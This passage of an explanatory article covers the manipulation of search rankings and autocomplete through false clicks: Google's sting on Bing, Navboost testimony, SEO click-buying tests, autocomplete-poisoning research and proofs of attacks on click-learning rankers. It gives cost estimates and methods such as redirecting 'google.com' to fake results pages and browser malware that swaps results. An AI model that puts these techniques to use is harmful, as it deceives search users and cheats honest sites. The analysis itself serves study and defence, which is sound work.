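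## Google's test of Bing with invented searches, 2010–2011

A little activity can have a large effect on a search engine's results for rare queries (tail queries), much as it can on the price of thinly traded shares. In December 2010 Google invented about 100 such queries to find out whether Microsoft's search engine, Bing, was copying its results by learning from people's clicks on Google. The test also showed that about 20 people could change what Bing displayed just by searching and clicking.

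### Why Google suspected Bing

Danny Sullivan broke the story on 1 February 2011 in Search Engine Land's *Google*, after Google had shown him its evidence. Around May 2010, Google's engineers had noticed that Bing was unusually good at handling rare misspellings. For example, Google corrected "torsoraphy" to "tarsorrhaphy", an eyelid operation, and listed a Wikipedia page about it first. Bing listed the same page first without correcting the spelling. Amit Singhal, who oversaw Google's ranking algorithm, found this strange and argued, in a blog post quoted in CBS News' *"Hiybbprqag?" How Google Tripped Up Microsoft*, that an engine that knew the correct spelling could have returned several more relevant pages.

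In October 2010 Google also found that Bing's top ten results overlapped with its own much more than before. It suspected that Internet Explorer, Microsoft's browser, was sending Microsoft data on what people did on Google, through either the Bing Toolbar or Suggested Sites, a feature that recommended websites similar to the one on the screen.

The address of a Google results page contains the search words, so a browser that reports the addresses people visit also reports their searches. The next address they visit usually shows which result they chose, as *Bing*, Sullivan's follow-up article in Search Engine Land, explains.

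### A hundred invented searches

Google's invented queries included "hiybbprqag", "mbzrxpgjys" and "indoswiftjobinproduction". Before the test, both engines found either nothing for them or a few poor matches. Google then wrote code to force a chosen page to the top of its results for each query, something it had long said it could not do. The code would withdraw the page if the query became even mildly popular.

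The planted pages were unrelated to the queries. According to Singhal, the queries didn't appear on the pages or in any links to them. For "hiybbprqag", Google planted a page about seating at a theatre in Los Angeles.

Google gave 20 engineers laptops with a fresh copy of Windows, Internet Explorer 8 and the Bing Toolbar. They turned on Suggested Sites and accepted the toolbar's default settings. From 17 December, they typed the invented queries into Google at home and clicked on the planted results. By 31 December, Bing had begun to show some of the planted pages for the same queries. Google counted between seven and nine successes, depending on when it checked.

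Even seven matches are too many for coincidence, because nothing else connected the pages with the queries. The engineers' activity had almost certainly reached Microsoft and changed Bing's results. Sullivan could still see examples in Bing a month later, although he doesn't make clear whether the engineers had stopped clicking by then. *Google accuses Microsoft's Bing of 'cheating, copying' search results* (Mintz, 2011) reported that Microsoft's technology then powered Yahoo's searches in five countries, including the US, so the effect may also have spread beyond Bing.

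### Copying, or learning from users?

Singhal called Bing's behaviour cheating. He compared it to riding through a marathon on someone else's back and jumping off just before the finish.

Harry Shum, the Microsoft vice president in charge of Bing, replied the same day in Bing's *Thoughts on search quality* (2011). He wrote that Bing's ranking algorithm used over 1,000 signals, a small part of which was clickstream data (a record of the pages people visit) from customers who had agreed to share it. He dismissed the test as a stunt to create "extreme outliers in tail query ranking". In Bing's *Setting the record straight*, his colleague Yusuf Mehdi denied that Bing copied any competitor and called the test a form of click fraud.

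The search specialist Daniel Tunkelang observed on his blog, The Noisy Channel (2011), that Google and Microsoft largely agreed about the facts but disagreed about whether Bing had done wrong. He agreed with Microsoft that users could share their own click data with anyone they liked. But he thought most users probably didn't know they were helping Bing, and that Microsoft should be more open about how much it gained from Google.

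The remaining factual question was whether Microsoft had singled Google out. Bing's managers told Sullivan that they had no Google signal, only a general "search signal" based on searches across many websites. Google's searches made up much of it because so many people used Google. Matt Cutts, the head of Google's anti-spam team, was sceptical. In *My thoughts on this week’s debate*, he pointed to a Microsoft research paper that had extracted about three million spelling corrections from three months of browser records. Its researchers had worked out how to tell from search engines' web addresses that a user had clicked on a suggested spelling. However, the passage Cutts quoted refers to "each search engine", not only Google, and a research paper doesn't establish how the live version of Bing worked.

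A reader of Cutts's post proposed a test that could have helped answer the question. Google could have put an invented word on an ordinary web page, clicked a link from there to an unrelated site, and checked whether Bing began to return that site for the word. If it did, Bing was learning from clicks in general. The reader wished Google had tried this before its accusation gave Microsoft a reason to change the algorithm.

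The test also doesn't show why the two engines' results had become more alike in October. Bing's managers attributed the change to a new ranking algorithm. Cutts said Google had suspected copying on many kinds of query and had chosen rare ones because they were the easiest to test. The test therefore didn't measure how much clicks on Google's results affected Bing's results for common searches.

### How a weak signal can decide a ranking

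Cutts objected that one signal out of 1,000 could still be important. He quoted the statistician Nate Silver, who pointed out that Bing might give the data from Google as much weight as the other 999 signals combined.

A signal doesn't need a large weight to decide the ranking for an invented query. Suppose a search engine ranks pages by adding up points from its signals, and clickstream data can contribute at most 1 point out of 1,000. For the query "movies", a planted page with 1 point would rank far below pages with hundreds. For "hiybbprqag", every other page has zero, so the same point puts the planted page first. Shum similarly described Bing as having many signals for common queries, fewer for rare ones and none for Google's invented ones. So the clickstream could have been as minor a signal as Microsoft claimed and still have produced the results that Google found.

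For real queries, even rare ones, Bing usually has some other evidence to use. Sullivan searched for "pontneddfechan", a small Welsh village, and only four of Bing's top ten results matched Google's. He also tried "bombilete", a misspelling of the rare word "bombilate". Bing listed a definition of the correct word first, although Google didn't correct the spelling or return that answer.

Edmond Lau, who identified himself as a former Google search engineer, thought Bing had behaved sensibly. In a comment reproduced in Credit Writedowns' *What’s really happening with Bing ‘Cheating’ and Copying Google Search Results*, he argued that if 20 people search for the same word and all go to the same site, that site is very likely the right answer when nothing else is known. His argument assumes that the users are independent and honest, but the clicks of 20 colleagues following instructions would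 look the same.

Shum's phrase "extreme outliers" therefore describes the queries better than the clicks. Hardly anyone would search for "hiybbprqag", but clicking on the top result of a search is ordinary. In that respect the test was a coordinated attack, and a filter for unusual clicks wouldn't have stopped it. A filter for unusual queries might have, but it would also have discarded a lot of useful data. According to the technology news site eWeek, Mehdi said in 2010 that a third of the queries Bing received in any month were new to it, and that it would never see many of them again. *Scale Effects in Web Search* (Liu, McAfee and colleagues, 2017) tracked new queries on two large search engines, some of which grew to 1,000–2,000 clicks a year, and found that ranking quality improved over the queries' lifetime, so an engine that ignored early clicks might learn more slowly.

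Bing's managers described a search signal that resembles a table linking each query to the pages people visited next, so the engineers' clicks amounted to poisoning. The test doesn't show whether the clicks also changed how much weight Bing gave each signal, which would have changed its results for other queries.

### How many false clicks does a page need?

Bing's formula was secret, but the effect of scarce data is easy to calculate for a simpler engine that ranks pages by their raw click-through rates. If a page has c clicks in n showings, and an attacker adds f showings that all end in a click, its rate becomes (c + f)/(n + f). To pass a target rate t, the attacker needs

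f > (t × n − c)/(1 − t)

Suppose the page has 200 clicks in 1,000 showings, a rate of 20%, and the page above it has a rate of 30%. The number of false clicks, f, must be more than 100/0.7, or 142.9, so the attacker needs 143.

| Showings so far | Clicks so far | False clicked showings needed to pass 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 20 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 143 |
| 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 142,858 |

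Twenty people who each made ten false searches a day could supply 143 clicks on the first day. They would need almost two years to supply 142,858 clicks, and by then new genuine data would have raised the number needed. For a page with no data, a single false click produces a rate of 100%, higher than almost any page could achieve with genuine clicks.

The table's figures are correct only if the rival's rate stays at 30%. If both pages appear in the same results, each false search also shows the rival's page without a click, which lowers its rate. If each page has already been shown 1,000 times, the attacker then needs only 101 false searches, after which the target has 301 clicks and the rival has 300. If each has been shown a million times, the attacker needs 100,001.

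### The pages that never appeared

By Lau's reasoning, nearly all the planted pages should have reached Bing, yet more than 90% didn't. Google told Sullivan that it didn't know why. Microsoft said that Bing might not have had enough confidence in the signal to use it, even when there was no other evidence. Sullivan concluded that the signal was weak.

He may be right, but a low success rate could also mean that the engineers didn't click enough. Sullivan doesn't report the number of clicks per query. If all 20 engineers had run every query once, they would have made 2,000 searches, or between 220 and 290 for each success. If they had run some queries much more often than others, the queries that failed might be the ones they ran least.

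If a search engine shows a page only when its confidence passes a threshold, a few extra clicks could separate the successes from the failures. Suppose, hypothetically, that an engine treats every new page as if it already had 10 clicks in 100 showings, and displays the page only if its click rate passes 30%. Twenty false clicks would raise the rate to 25% (30 in 120) and leave the page hidden, while 29 would raise it to 30.2% (39 in 129) and make it appear.

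Other possible explanations are that Microsoft received only some of the data or discarded repeated clicks as spam. Google could have learned more by giving some queries one click, others ten and others a hundred, and by varying the number of people who clicked. The test is strong evidence that injected clicks could change Bing's results, but it gives little indication of how many an attacker would need.

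### What an ordinary attacker lacks

Google controlled the results page its engineers clicked on, an advantage hardly anyone else could have. A spammer who wants Bing to list a page for a rare query can't make Google rank that page first, and if Google doesn't list it at all, the spammer has no result to click.

A commenter on The Noisy Channel suggested a way around this. A spammer could pay 100 people a total of $100 to change a setting on their computers so that "google.com" led to the spammer's server, which would show a fake results page. Their browsers would then report clicks that seemed to come from Google. The commenter predicted that such attacks would force Microsoft to abandon the signal, but didn't report that anyone had tried one.

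An even simpler method, searching on Google and then typing in the target page's address, might have worked if Bing treated whatever page a person visited after a search as the chosen result. The two companies' public statements don't make clear whether Bing checked that the page was among the results.

Google also chose queries that nobody searches for, such as "hiybbprqag", so manipulating their results would be worthless to a spammer. A spammer needs a query that real people make, and those people's clicks compete with the false ones. The most promising targets would probably be rare but valuable searches, such as an uncommon misspelling of an expensive product's name.

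Chapman (2011) reported in *Microsoft riled by charge Bing is a copy cat* that Google asked Microsoft to stop using the data. Stefan Weitz, Bing's director, refused to exclude such a large share of web traffic unless using it made the results worse. Microsoft still collects similar data through Edge, the browser that replaced Internet Explorer. The data can include a person's search words, the results displayed and the links clicked, even on sites that Microsoft doesn't own. Users can turn the collection off. Microsoft removes information that identifies the person or device. This protects privacy, but it may also make it harder to tell whether 20 clicks came from 20 people or from one, unless Microsoft checks for repeated clicks before removing the information.

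## Click data and search suggestions at Google

Google objected when Bing learned from clicks on Google's results, but Google's own ranking also uses clicks. The company avoided confirming this for years. Most of the reliable evidence comes from an antitrust case that the US Justice Department and a group of states brought over Google's dominance in search. Google's engineers testified in the case, and the court released internal documents.

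### A table of 13 months of clicks

One of these documents is the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), an exhibit containing notes of a conversation between Nayak, an outside expert and lawyers. According to the notes, Google groups over 100 raw signals about a page into fewer top-level signals, then combines these into a single score that determines the page's rank in the results. One of the signals, Navboost, measures how often users click on a page for a given query, using the most recent 13 months of data, separated by location and device type.

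Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, said Navboost was "just a big table" and not a machine-learning system, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025). A row might record that one page got two clicks for a query and another got three, so false clicks would poison only particular rows. Google's Pandu Nayak testified that Navboost was "one of the important signals", according to *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google's Pandu Nayak*.

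Google also uses search data in models that do learn. It trained one of them, RankEmbed, on a sample from a single month of searches. Poisoning such a model would be much harder than poisoning a row of the table, because Google handles roughly 14 billion searches a day, according to Tech Policy Press' *Without a Payment Ban, What Can We Expect*. A million false searches would be about one in every 400,000 searches in a month.

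According to the notes of Nayak's call, Google avoids simply "predicting clicks", because clicks are "easily manipulated" and a poor guide to what improves the user's experience. This is consistent with Google's use of Navboost, which is one signal among many, whereas a system built only to predict clicks would learn from every false click as if it were a correct answer. Nayak also described an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. It favoured links that were already at the top, so an engineer modified it to allow for position.

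### What the count costs an attacker

Suppose people click on a page 100 times a month for a certain query, so that Google's 13 months of data include 1,300 clicks. An attacker who wants to double the count within a month needs 1,300 false clicks, compared with 100 if Google kept only one month of data. But the longer memory would also keep the false clicks in the count for 13 months unless Google removed them. It gives less protection against a patient attacker, who would need 100 false clicks a month in either case but would have to keep adding them for 13 months instead of one.

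The separate figures for each location and device make a worldwide attack harder and a local one easier. If the 1,300 clicks are spread evenly across ten regions and two types of device, each combination has only 65. A plumber who wants customers in one region could double the click count for phones there with 65 false clicks, provided they appeared to come from phones in that region.

Mixing clicks with other signals can raise the cost much more. According to the notes, Google's top-level signals add up the logarithms of raw signals, each multiplied by a weight. If clicks entered the score in this way, with weight w, a page's score would be

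score = w × ln(clicks) + points from other signals

If the target page and a rival have equal clicks but the rival leads by 1 point on other signals, the attacker has to multiply the target's clicks by e^(1/w) to catch up. That is about 7.4 times if w is 0.5 and about 55 times if w is 0.25.

| Clicks in memory | False clicks needed, w = 0.5 | False clicks needed, w = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64 | 536 |
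| 1,000 | 6,390 | 53,600 |
| 100,000 | 639,000 | 5.4 million |

These weights are invented, since Google's are secret. But the formula shows why a rare query is a much easier target even when clicks carry the same weight for every query. In the formula, halving that weight squares the multiplier, so Google could make manipulation very difficult without ignoring clicks altogether.

Google may also limit how much clicks can help a page. According to another exhibit, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, engineers usually pass a signal through a sigmoid or similar function and choose its threshold by hand. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that levels off at both ends. Once a page's clicks are well past the threshold, further clicks add almost nothing, so an attacker can't use them to make up for much weaker scores on other signals.

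The same exhibit mentions how long a user stays on a page before returning to the results. Zyppy's *How Google Click Signals Drive SEO Rankings and AI Answers*, a search marketer's reading of leaked Google documentation, describes a field called "badClicks" for visits that end immediately. If Google discounts such visits, whoever fakes a click also has to stay on the page for a believable time. Making a thousand two-minute visits by hand would take a total of about 33 hours.

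### What Google said, and what its engineers testified

In 2015 Gary Illyes, a Google analyst, told a search conference that Google used clicks mainly for evaluation and experiments. He later explained that in a typical experiment, Google shows a modified ranking to about 1% of users and compares their clicks with other users' clicks. He admitted that clicks also shaped personalised results, but said using them directly in ranking made little sense because so many people were adding noise. Google's Andrey Lipattsev took the same position in March 2016, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google vs. Moz On Clicks Influencing Search Ranking* (2016).

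Lehman's testimony in 2023 was quite different. "Pretty much everyone knows we're using clicks in rankings," he said, as quoted in Search Engine Land's *Former Googler*. A government lawyer asked him about a slide with instructions for employees not to discuss the use of clicks in search. A reporter at the trial, who said their notes were incomplete, thought Google gave these instructions because it didn't want people to believe they could manipulate its results.

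If that was the reason, Google's earlier denials are weak evidence about how its ranking worked. Perficient's *Why CTR Isn't a Ranking Factor* (2016) concluded that click-through rates affected ranking directly only in limited niche cases, which is hard to reconcile with Nayak's testimony about Navboost. But the testimony doesn't show that manipulation works, because Google can count clicks and still discard most of the false ones.

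Clicks may also matter less now. Lehman testified that newer systems for interpreting text needed less user data. According to the notes of Nayak's 2025 call, Google had been training its models on data from shorter periods, such as 90 or 60 days, and was rethinking its entire search system around large language models.

### Do false clicks move Google's results?

Outsiders can test whether clicks affect Google's rankings only by sending clicks and watching for changes. On 30 April 2014 the search marketer Rand Fishkin asked his Twitter followers to search for a rare phrase and click on his blog post, which had ranked seventh for a week. Three hours later it ranked first in the US. He reported in SparkToro's *Queries & Clicks May Influence Google's Results More Directly Than Previously Suspected* that the post received 228 visits from Google that day, compared with seven the day before.

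In six other countries the post ranked between sixth and ninth. Fishkin suspected that it had risen only in the US because most of the clicks came from there, which would be consistent with Google counting clicks separately for each location. However, he did not give the post's earlier positions in the other countries. He also warned that his tweet might have brought the post new links, which could have raised its ranking without the clicks.

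Fishkin repeated the exercise in June 2015, and a page rose from fourth to first. It soon fell back to its earlier position, according to Elephate's *Click-through Rate is Not a Ranking Factor*. A plain 13-month count of clicks can't explain the quick drop, because the clicks would have stayed in the count until 2016. Google may have identified the clicks as false and removed them, or another part of the ranking may respond briefly to sudden interest. The second explanation is plausible because the court found that Google uses user data to keep its results fresh, among many other purposes.

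The largest of these tests used bots rather than people and failed. *Is CTR A Ranking Factor In Organic Results?* describes programs that searched Google, clicked on Góralewicz's site and stayed for two to four minutes, each time from a different internet address. They made up to 21,000 visits a day in March 2015. His main target was the query "negative SEO", for which his page already ranked between second and fourth. The page didn't move for two months, then fell sharply around 1 June.

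Góralewicz concluded that click-through rate wasn't a ranking factor, but given the size of his test, Google probably discounted the clicks or capped their effect. The query normally had about 1,600 searches a month, or 20,800 in 13 months. He reported an increase of 3,781%, which implies about 60,000 extra searches, nearly three times the genuine total for the whole period. If Google had added these to a simple count and given the count any real weight, the page's ranking should have changed. Góralewicz believed that his clicks had escaped filtering because the searches appeared in Google Trends, Google's public record of popular searches, but Google could easily apply a stricter filter for ranking.

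Clicks from real people haven't always worked better than clicks from bots. Dan Petrovic, an Australian search marketer, hired 1,500 workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. They searched for a commercially valuable term, searched again with a brand name added, and clicked on the test site. Petrovic saw no change in the rankings. The workers made about 500 clicks on a typical day. Over half came from India and nearly all came from desktop computers, so they would have added little to the click counts for phones or for other countries.

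A smaller test by Petrovic's company, DEJAN, did include a comparison. It used two newly registered domains, and 100 participants clicked on only one of them for two weeks. The two sites generally moved up and down together until the tenth day, when the clicked site took the lead. DEJAN attributed the lead to a stray link and concluded that small differences in clicks had no significant effect. With only one site in each condition, the data are about as consistent with a small effect as with no effect.

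Search Engine Land's *Test points to likely influence of click-through rate on search rankings* reached a more positive conclusion from one neglected site and nine keywords, but called its evidence anecdotal. Firms that sell clicks are less cautious. Search Engine World's *Does Buying Clicks Actually Improve Google Rankings?* explains that they promise real people will search for a keyword, click on the client's site and so improve its ranking, but this is an unverified sales claim. In another unverified account, a marketer called alexsavy writes that bought traffic used to have a fast and obvious effect but later gave mixed results.

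None of these tests assigned clicks at random across many similar pages, so they can't separate the effect of the clicks from the ordinary daily movement of rankings. A researcher could pick 200 pages with middling ranks for rare queries, have people click on a random half of them, and compare the two groups after a day, a month and a year. On current evidence, a crowd of real people can probably lift a page briefly for a rare query, but lasting gains remain unproven, and large numbers of automated clicks have a poor record.

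### Manipulated search suggestions

Outsiders have measured the manipulation of search suggestions much better. When someone starts typing a query, the search engine suggests ways to complete it, based mainly on what other people have searched for and how recently. So an attacker only needs to search for the desired phrase many times. If real users then choose the suggestion, their searches may help keep it in place.

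In *Game of Missuggestions* (2018), Wang, Mi and colleagues collected suggestions from Google, Bing and Yahoo every day from 9 February to 9 May 2017. They started with about a million popular search terms, entered the resulting suggestions as new searches, and gathered 114 million pairs of a search term and a suggestion. One suggestion for "online backup free download" added the word "strongvault", the name of a program that installed unwanted advertising software.

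The researchers couldn't see the search engines' records, so they looked for suggestions that didn't fit the original search term. A first classifier compared the meanings of the words, since a manipulated suggestion often adds an obscure product name that rarely appears near the original term. This reduced the 114 million pairs to about a million. A second classifier compared the search results with and without the suggestion. For example, "norton", a well-known brand, appeared often in the results for the original backup query, but "strongvault" didn't appear in the top 100.

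Wang and colleagues trained the classifiers on ordinary suggestions and on ones that manipulation companies had advertised as their own work. They estimated that 0.48% of Google's suggestions were manipulated, compared with 0.37% of Bing's and 0.2% of Yahoo's. About a sixth of the manipulated suggestions on Google were among the top three for their search term. Some promoted payday loans, although Google had banned ads for them.

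The manipulated suggestions lasted 34 days on average, much longer than Fishkin's page stayed at the top, and 39% of them lasted more than 30 days. Legitimate suggestions lasted 63 days on average. Data collection ran for only about 90 days, so both kinds may have lasted longer than measured.

The estimate of 0.48% is less certain than the scale of the data suggests. Wang and colleagues checked 1,000 flagged suggestions by hand and judged 95.4% to be manipulated, but they looked for much the same signs as the classifiers, such as an obscure product that didn't match what the user wanted. Genuine searches for a little-known company could produce the same signs. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that individual cases are hard to verify without the search records. Their method would also miss manipulated suggestions that looked natural, so the true share could be higher or lower.

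The researchers' best evidence that the method works is a campaign they bought themselves. They set up a website and paid a US company to promote a phrase. The company's workers searched for the phrase on Google, clicked on the website and then followed another link there. Within a month, the phrase ranked first among Google's suggestions. The site received an average of 5.4 visits a day through Google, or about 160 in a month, from 102 computers in 78 places. This was only one campaign, however, and there could have been more searches than recorded visits.

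Other services automate the work. About 10,000 websites had installed code from one such service, which made a visitor's browser send promotional searches to Chinese search engines on each visit. The searches came from the visitors' many different IP addresses, so blocking individual addresses would do little to stop them.

Petrovic's 1,500 workers, by contrast, failed to change Google's suggestions. He had chosen a valuable search term, for which genuine searches probably outnumbered theirs, and he thought a proper follow-up would need more workers and more time. His account is undated, so it can't show whether Google's defences have improved. Wang and colleagues reported 100 examples to the search engines. Google responded, and may since have blocked the most obvious patterns, such as the 1,446 suggestions that ended with "by" and a web address. A new measurement would be needed to establish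 how common manipulation is today.

### The order to share click data

In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta, who had found that Google illegally maintained its monopoly, ordered the company to share some of its data with rivals. Thirteen months of Google's user data equal more than 17 years of Bing's, according to extracts from his opinion in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Court Docs* (2025). The order covers the data behind Glue, which, like the related system Navboost, links queries and results to clicks, hovers and other actions. Rivals can receive user data at least twice, but the total number of transfers is limited. They can also receive a single list of the pages in Google's index, without Google's measures of popularity and quality.

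Tech Policy Press doubts that occasional transfers will help rivals much, because 15% of the queries Google receives each day are new. In a sample examined by the plaintiffs' expert, 93% of queries had reached only Google. Rivals most need the data for rare queries, where a few false clicks also have the most influence. Although no one has observed it, a rival that ranked pages with Google's data could inherit false clicks and might keep them after Google had removed them from its own table.

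If the reporter understood Lehman correctly, Google already relied partly on secrecy to defend against manipulation. An attacker who obtained the data could use them to see which queries have few clicks and how far behind a page is. But the order gives the data to approved competitors, not to the public. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued on 5 December, requires these competitors to meet security standards, accept regular audits and show a plan to compete.

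Google warned at a hearing that "the incentives for mischief" would be enormous. A company might qualify, then abandon its plan to compete and misuse the data, so Google wanted every recipient to requalify each year. The plaintiffs called this "unnecessary red tape" and preferred to audit companies that came under suspicion. Mehta sided with Google because an audit might come too late to prevent the harm. The dispute concerned dishonest recipients and users' privacy rather than false clicks, but annual checks would also make it harder for a click seller to pose as a search company.

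According to the notes of Nayak's call, a few hundred combinations of queries and results would be enough to approximate certain Google signals. The point was that rivals could copy Google with little data. The argument also makes disclosure seem less important to manipulators, because anyone can collect a few hundred results pages by searching, with or without the order. An approximation of a signal would still not reveal the number of clicks behind it.

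A year after the September ruling, the data-sharing plan was still in preparation and under appeal. On 5 October 2026 the two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear their cross-appeals as soon as 9 December (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Google also complained that month that the enforcers were demanding measures beyond the original order (Law360, *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*). At a hearing on 30 October the judge said he was concerned about how long the preparations were taking (Koenig, 2026, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*).

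## Experiments on rankers that learn from clicks

Outsiders who send false clicks to Google or Bing can only guess why a page's rank did or didn't change. In a laboratory, researchers can choose the ranker, set how often people click each item and count every false click. They have mostly studied rankers built on bandit algorithms, which repeatedly choose among options, receive feedback only on the options they chose, and have to balance trying other options against using the best one so far. Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* that industry widely uses these algorithms to recommend news, display advertisements and improve search results. The testimony about Google's Navboost describes only a table of counts, so findings about bandit algorithms may not apply to Navboost.

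### Click rate plus a bonus

A common type of bandit algorithm gives each item a score called an upper confidence bound (UCB):

score = clicks/showings + 3σ × √(ln t / showings)

The first term is the item's click-through rate so far. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, where t is the number of the current visit and σ measures how much the feedback varies by chance. The ranker shows the item with the highest score, or fills a list with the highest-scoring items, and then updates its counts with the visitor's clicks. An item's bonus shrinks each time the ranker shows it and otherwise grows slowly with ln t, so the ranker eventually retries items it has stopped showing.

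Suppose a ranker with σ = 0.1 shows one of two results, A or B, at each visit. People click A 50% of the time and B 40%. After 20 visits the ranker has shown each result ten times, with five clicks on A and four on B. An attacker then deletes four of A's clicks.

| Visit | Clicks on A | Score of A | Score of B | Ranker shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21, without the attack | 5 in 10 | 0.666 | 0.566 | A |
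| 21, after the attack | 1 in 10 | 0.266 | 0.566 | B |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.349 | 0.425 | B |
| 32,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.406 | 0.405 | A |

The ranker collects no data on A, the better result, for almost 32,000 visits, although showing it a few dozen times would probably reveal the mistake. When the ranker shows A again, the visitor has an even chance of clicking it. If the visitor clicks, A's score rises to 0.47, so the ranker keeps showing A, and the data should soon show that it is better. Otherwise, the ranker doesn't show A again until about visit 145,000.

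An attacker who is still watching can keep A away until about visit 715,000 by deleting that click and the next one. The attack therefore takes four deletions for the first 32,000 visits and at most two more for the next 680,000.

A larger bonus gives better protection. Yes-or-no feedback such as clicks can justify a σ of up to 0.5, and with that value the same ranker would show A again at about visit 34. But it would also show poor results more often when nobody was attacking it.

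### Why the attack is cheap

Jun and colleagues proved that an attacker can exploit this weakness in general. Their attacker sits between the users and the algorithm, sees each choice and its reward, and can change the reward before the algorithm receives it. The attacker wants the algorithm to choose a particular target item but doesn't know any item's true average. Whenever the algorithm chooses a rival, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to put the rival's average below the target's, with a safety margin. With high probability, a UCB algorithm then chooses each rival no more than

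2 + 9 × (σ²/Δ₀²) × ln T

times in T rounds, where Δ₀ is a part of the margin that the attacker sets. If Δ₀ equals σ, the limit is 64 times in 1,000 rounds and 147 times in ten million. The attacker has to act only when the algorithm chooses a rival, so the total size of the alterations also grows roughly as ln T.

In simulations with two items and ten million rounds, a UCB algorithm chose the worse item 156 times without interference and in all but two rounds when attacked. Jun and colleagues also attacked an ε-greedy algorithm, which usually chooses the item with the best average but sometimes picks one at random. Over 10,000 rounds, the attack raised the number of times the algorithm chose the worse item from 6 to 9,994.

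An attacker who knows in advance how many rounds, T, the attack must last can manipulate the rewards even less, by a total that grows as √ln T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reports the same growth for its own attack and gives the first lower bound on the total manipulation required, which suggests that little further improvement is possible.

All these attacks lower the rivals' rewards. Jun and colleagues point out that raising the target's rewards instead would take far more manipulation. If the attack succeeds, the algorithm chooses the target in nearly every round, so the attacker has to raise the target's reward nearly as often. By contrast, once the algorithm has abandoned a rival, the attacker hardly needs to manipulate that rival's rewards any further.

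### From rewards to clicks

Jun and colleagues' attacker can subtract any amount from a reward, so one very large early change can achieve much of the attack's effect. Such an outlier attack is impossible with clicks, because an attacker can do no more to a click than delete it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) adapted the attack to this limit by spreading it over many coordinated deletions. When deleting one click can't bring a rival below the latest estimate for the target, their attacker uses the most recent estimate for which a deletion was enough. They proved that the attacker can always follow this rule with valid clicks.

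Their theorems guarantee that over T visits, the ranker selects the target T − o(T) times while the attacker changes only o(T) clicks, where o(T) is any quantity that becomes a negligible share of T as T grows. The ranker therefore eventually shows the target at almost every visit, while the number of changed clicks becomes tiny compared with the number of visits.

For a ranker that shows one item at a time, Zuo and colleagues' limit on how many times each rival is shown is 1 + (3/Δ₀²) × ln T. The table applies this limit to ten items with Δ₀ = 0.1. The last column gives a hypothetical number of changed clicks, which starts at 1,000 and also grows as ln T.

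| Visits (T) | Most visits without the target | Share of visits | Clicks changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31,100 | 31% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 37,300 | 3.7% | 1,200 |
| 10 million | 43,500 | 0.44% | 1,400 |
| 1 billion | 56,000 | 0.006% | 1,800 |

The guarantee is therefore strong for a very busy website but weak for a small one. At 100,000 visits, the attack could fail almost a third of the time and the guarantee would still hold. An attack may do much better than its guarantee, so the experiments matter as well as the theorems.

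### Attacks on whole lists

What a search engine learns from clicks depends on how people read the list of results, which researchers commonly model in two ways. In the position-based model, a visitor looks at each position with a fixed probability, which is lower further down the page, and may click several items. In the cascade model, the visitor reads down from the top and stops at the first click.

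Zuo and colleagues attacked a UCB ranker designed for the position-based model. Their attacker picks a few other items at random, just enough to fill the list alongside the target, and deletes clicks on everything outside this group. The ranker learns to show the group and rarely shows anything else. Deleting clicks on every item except the target works badly because the ranker must still fill the other places in the list, so the attacker has to delete clicks on those items at every visit.

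The attack was tested over 100,000 rounds on synthetic data, with 8 places for 16 items, and on data from the film-rating site MovieLens, with 10 places for 100 films. Deleting every rival's clicks failed to promote the target, even though the number of deleted clicks kept growing in proportion to the number of rounds. A simpler attack that also spared clicks on some companion items but deleted all others promoted the target about as well as the full method, which changed 50% fewer clicks on the synthetic data and 40% fewer on the film data.

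The cost also depends on how far down the list visitors read. Its theoretical limit grows with 1/κ², where κ is the probability that a visitor looks at the last place on the list. If κ is 10% instead of 50%, the limit is 25 times higher.

Zuo and colleagues also designed an attack that doesn't require knowing which ranker is in use. It deletes a rival's clicks at random, with a probability based on how much better the rival is than the target. If people click the rival 50% of the time and the target 40% of the time, deleting a fifth of the rival's clicks would make the two look equal, and the attacker deletes somewhat more to be safe. This works against any ranker that shows inferior items only about ln T times, but it has to tamper with more clicks than an attack designed for a particular ranker.

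### Attack, then quit

*Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) studied rankers that make more permanent decisions. One, BatchRank, shows all the items a set number of times and splits them into a better and a worse group once the difference is clear. It repeats the process within each group, but never moves an item from the worse group back to the better one. Another, TopRank, records which items have clearly beaten which others and ranks them accordingly.

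Their "attack-then-quit" method controls all clicks for a short opening period. The attacker reports a click on the target whenever it appears on the list and deletes all clicks on other items. BatchRank then puts the target alone in the top group, where it stays after the attack ends. For 50 items and 100,000 rounds, their formulas give an opening period of about 9,200 rounds for BatchRank and 3,500 for TopRank.

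Wang and colleagues simulated lists of five items chosen from 50, using invented click rates and MovieLens ratings. Attack-then-quit put the target first in almost every round against both rankers. Stopping early was much less successful against three UCB rankers. Neither deleting all the rivals' clicks for 2,000 rounds nor adding clicks to the target for the same period kept the target on top in the long run. This is probably because the bonus made the rankers try the rivals again after the attacker had stopped, when real clicks could correct the error.

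The same paper describes a second method, which changes the list that the visitor sees instead of the clicks. The attacker adds some very unattractive items to the collection. When the ranker chooses a good rival to the target, malware in the visitor's browser shows one of the unattractive items in its place. The visitor doesn't click it, and the ranker counts the missing click against the rival. This worked against all five rankers tested, including the three UCB rankers, but speed varied greatly. With position-based clicks, TopRank put the target first after about 500 rounds, while BatchRank took about 60,000.

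The MovieLens tests by both teams are less realistic than they sound. Both teams simulated clicks, using people's film ratings to set the probability of a click. The tests involved no real searches or attacks on a working website.

### Can a click farm do any of this?

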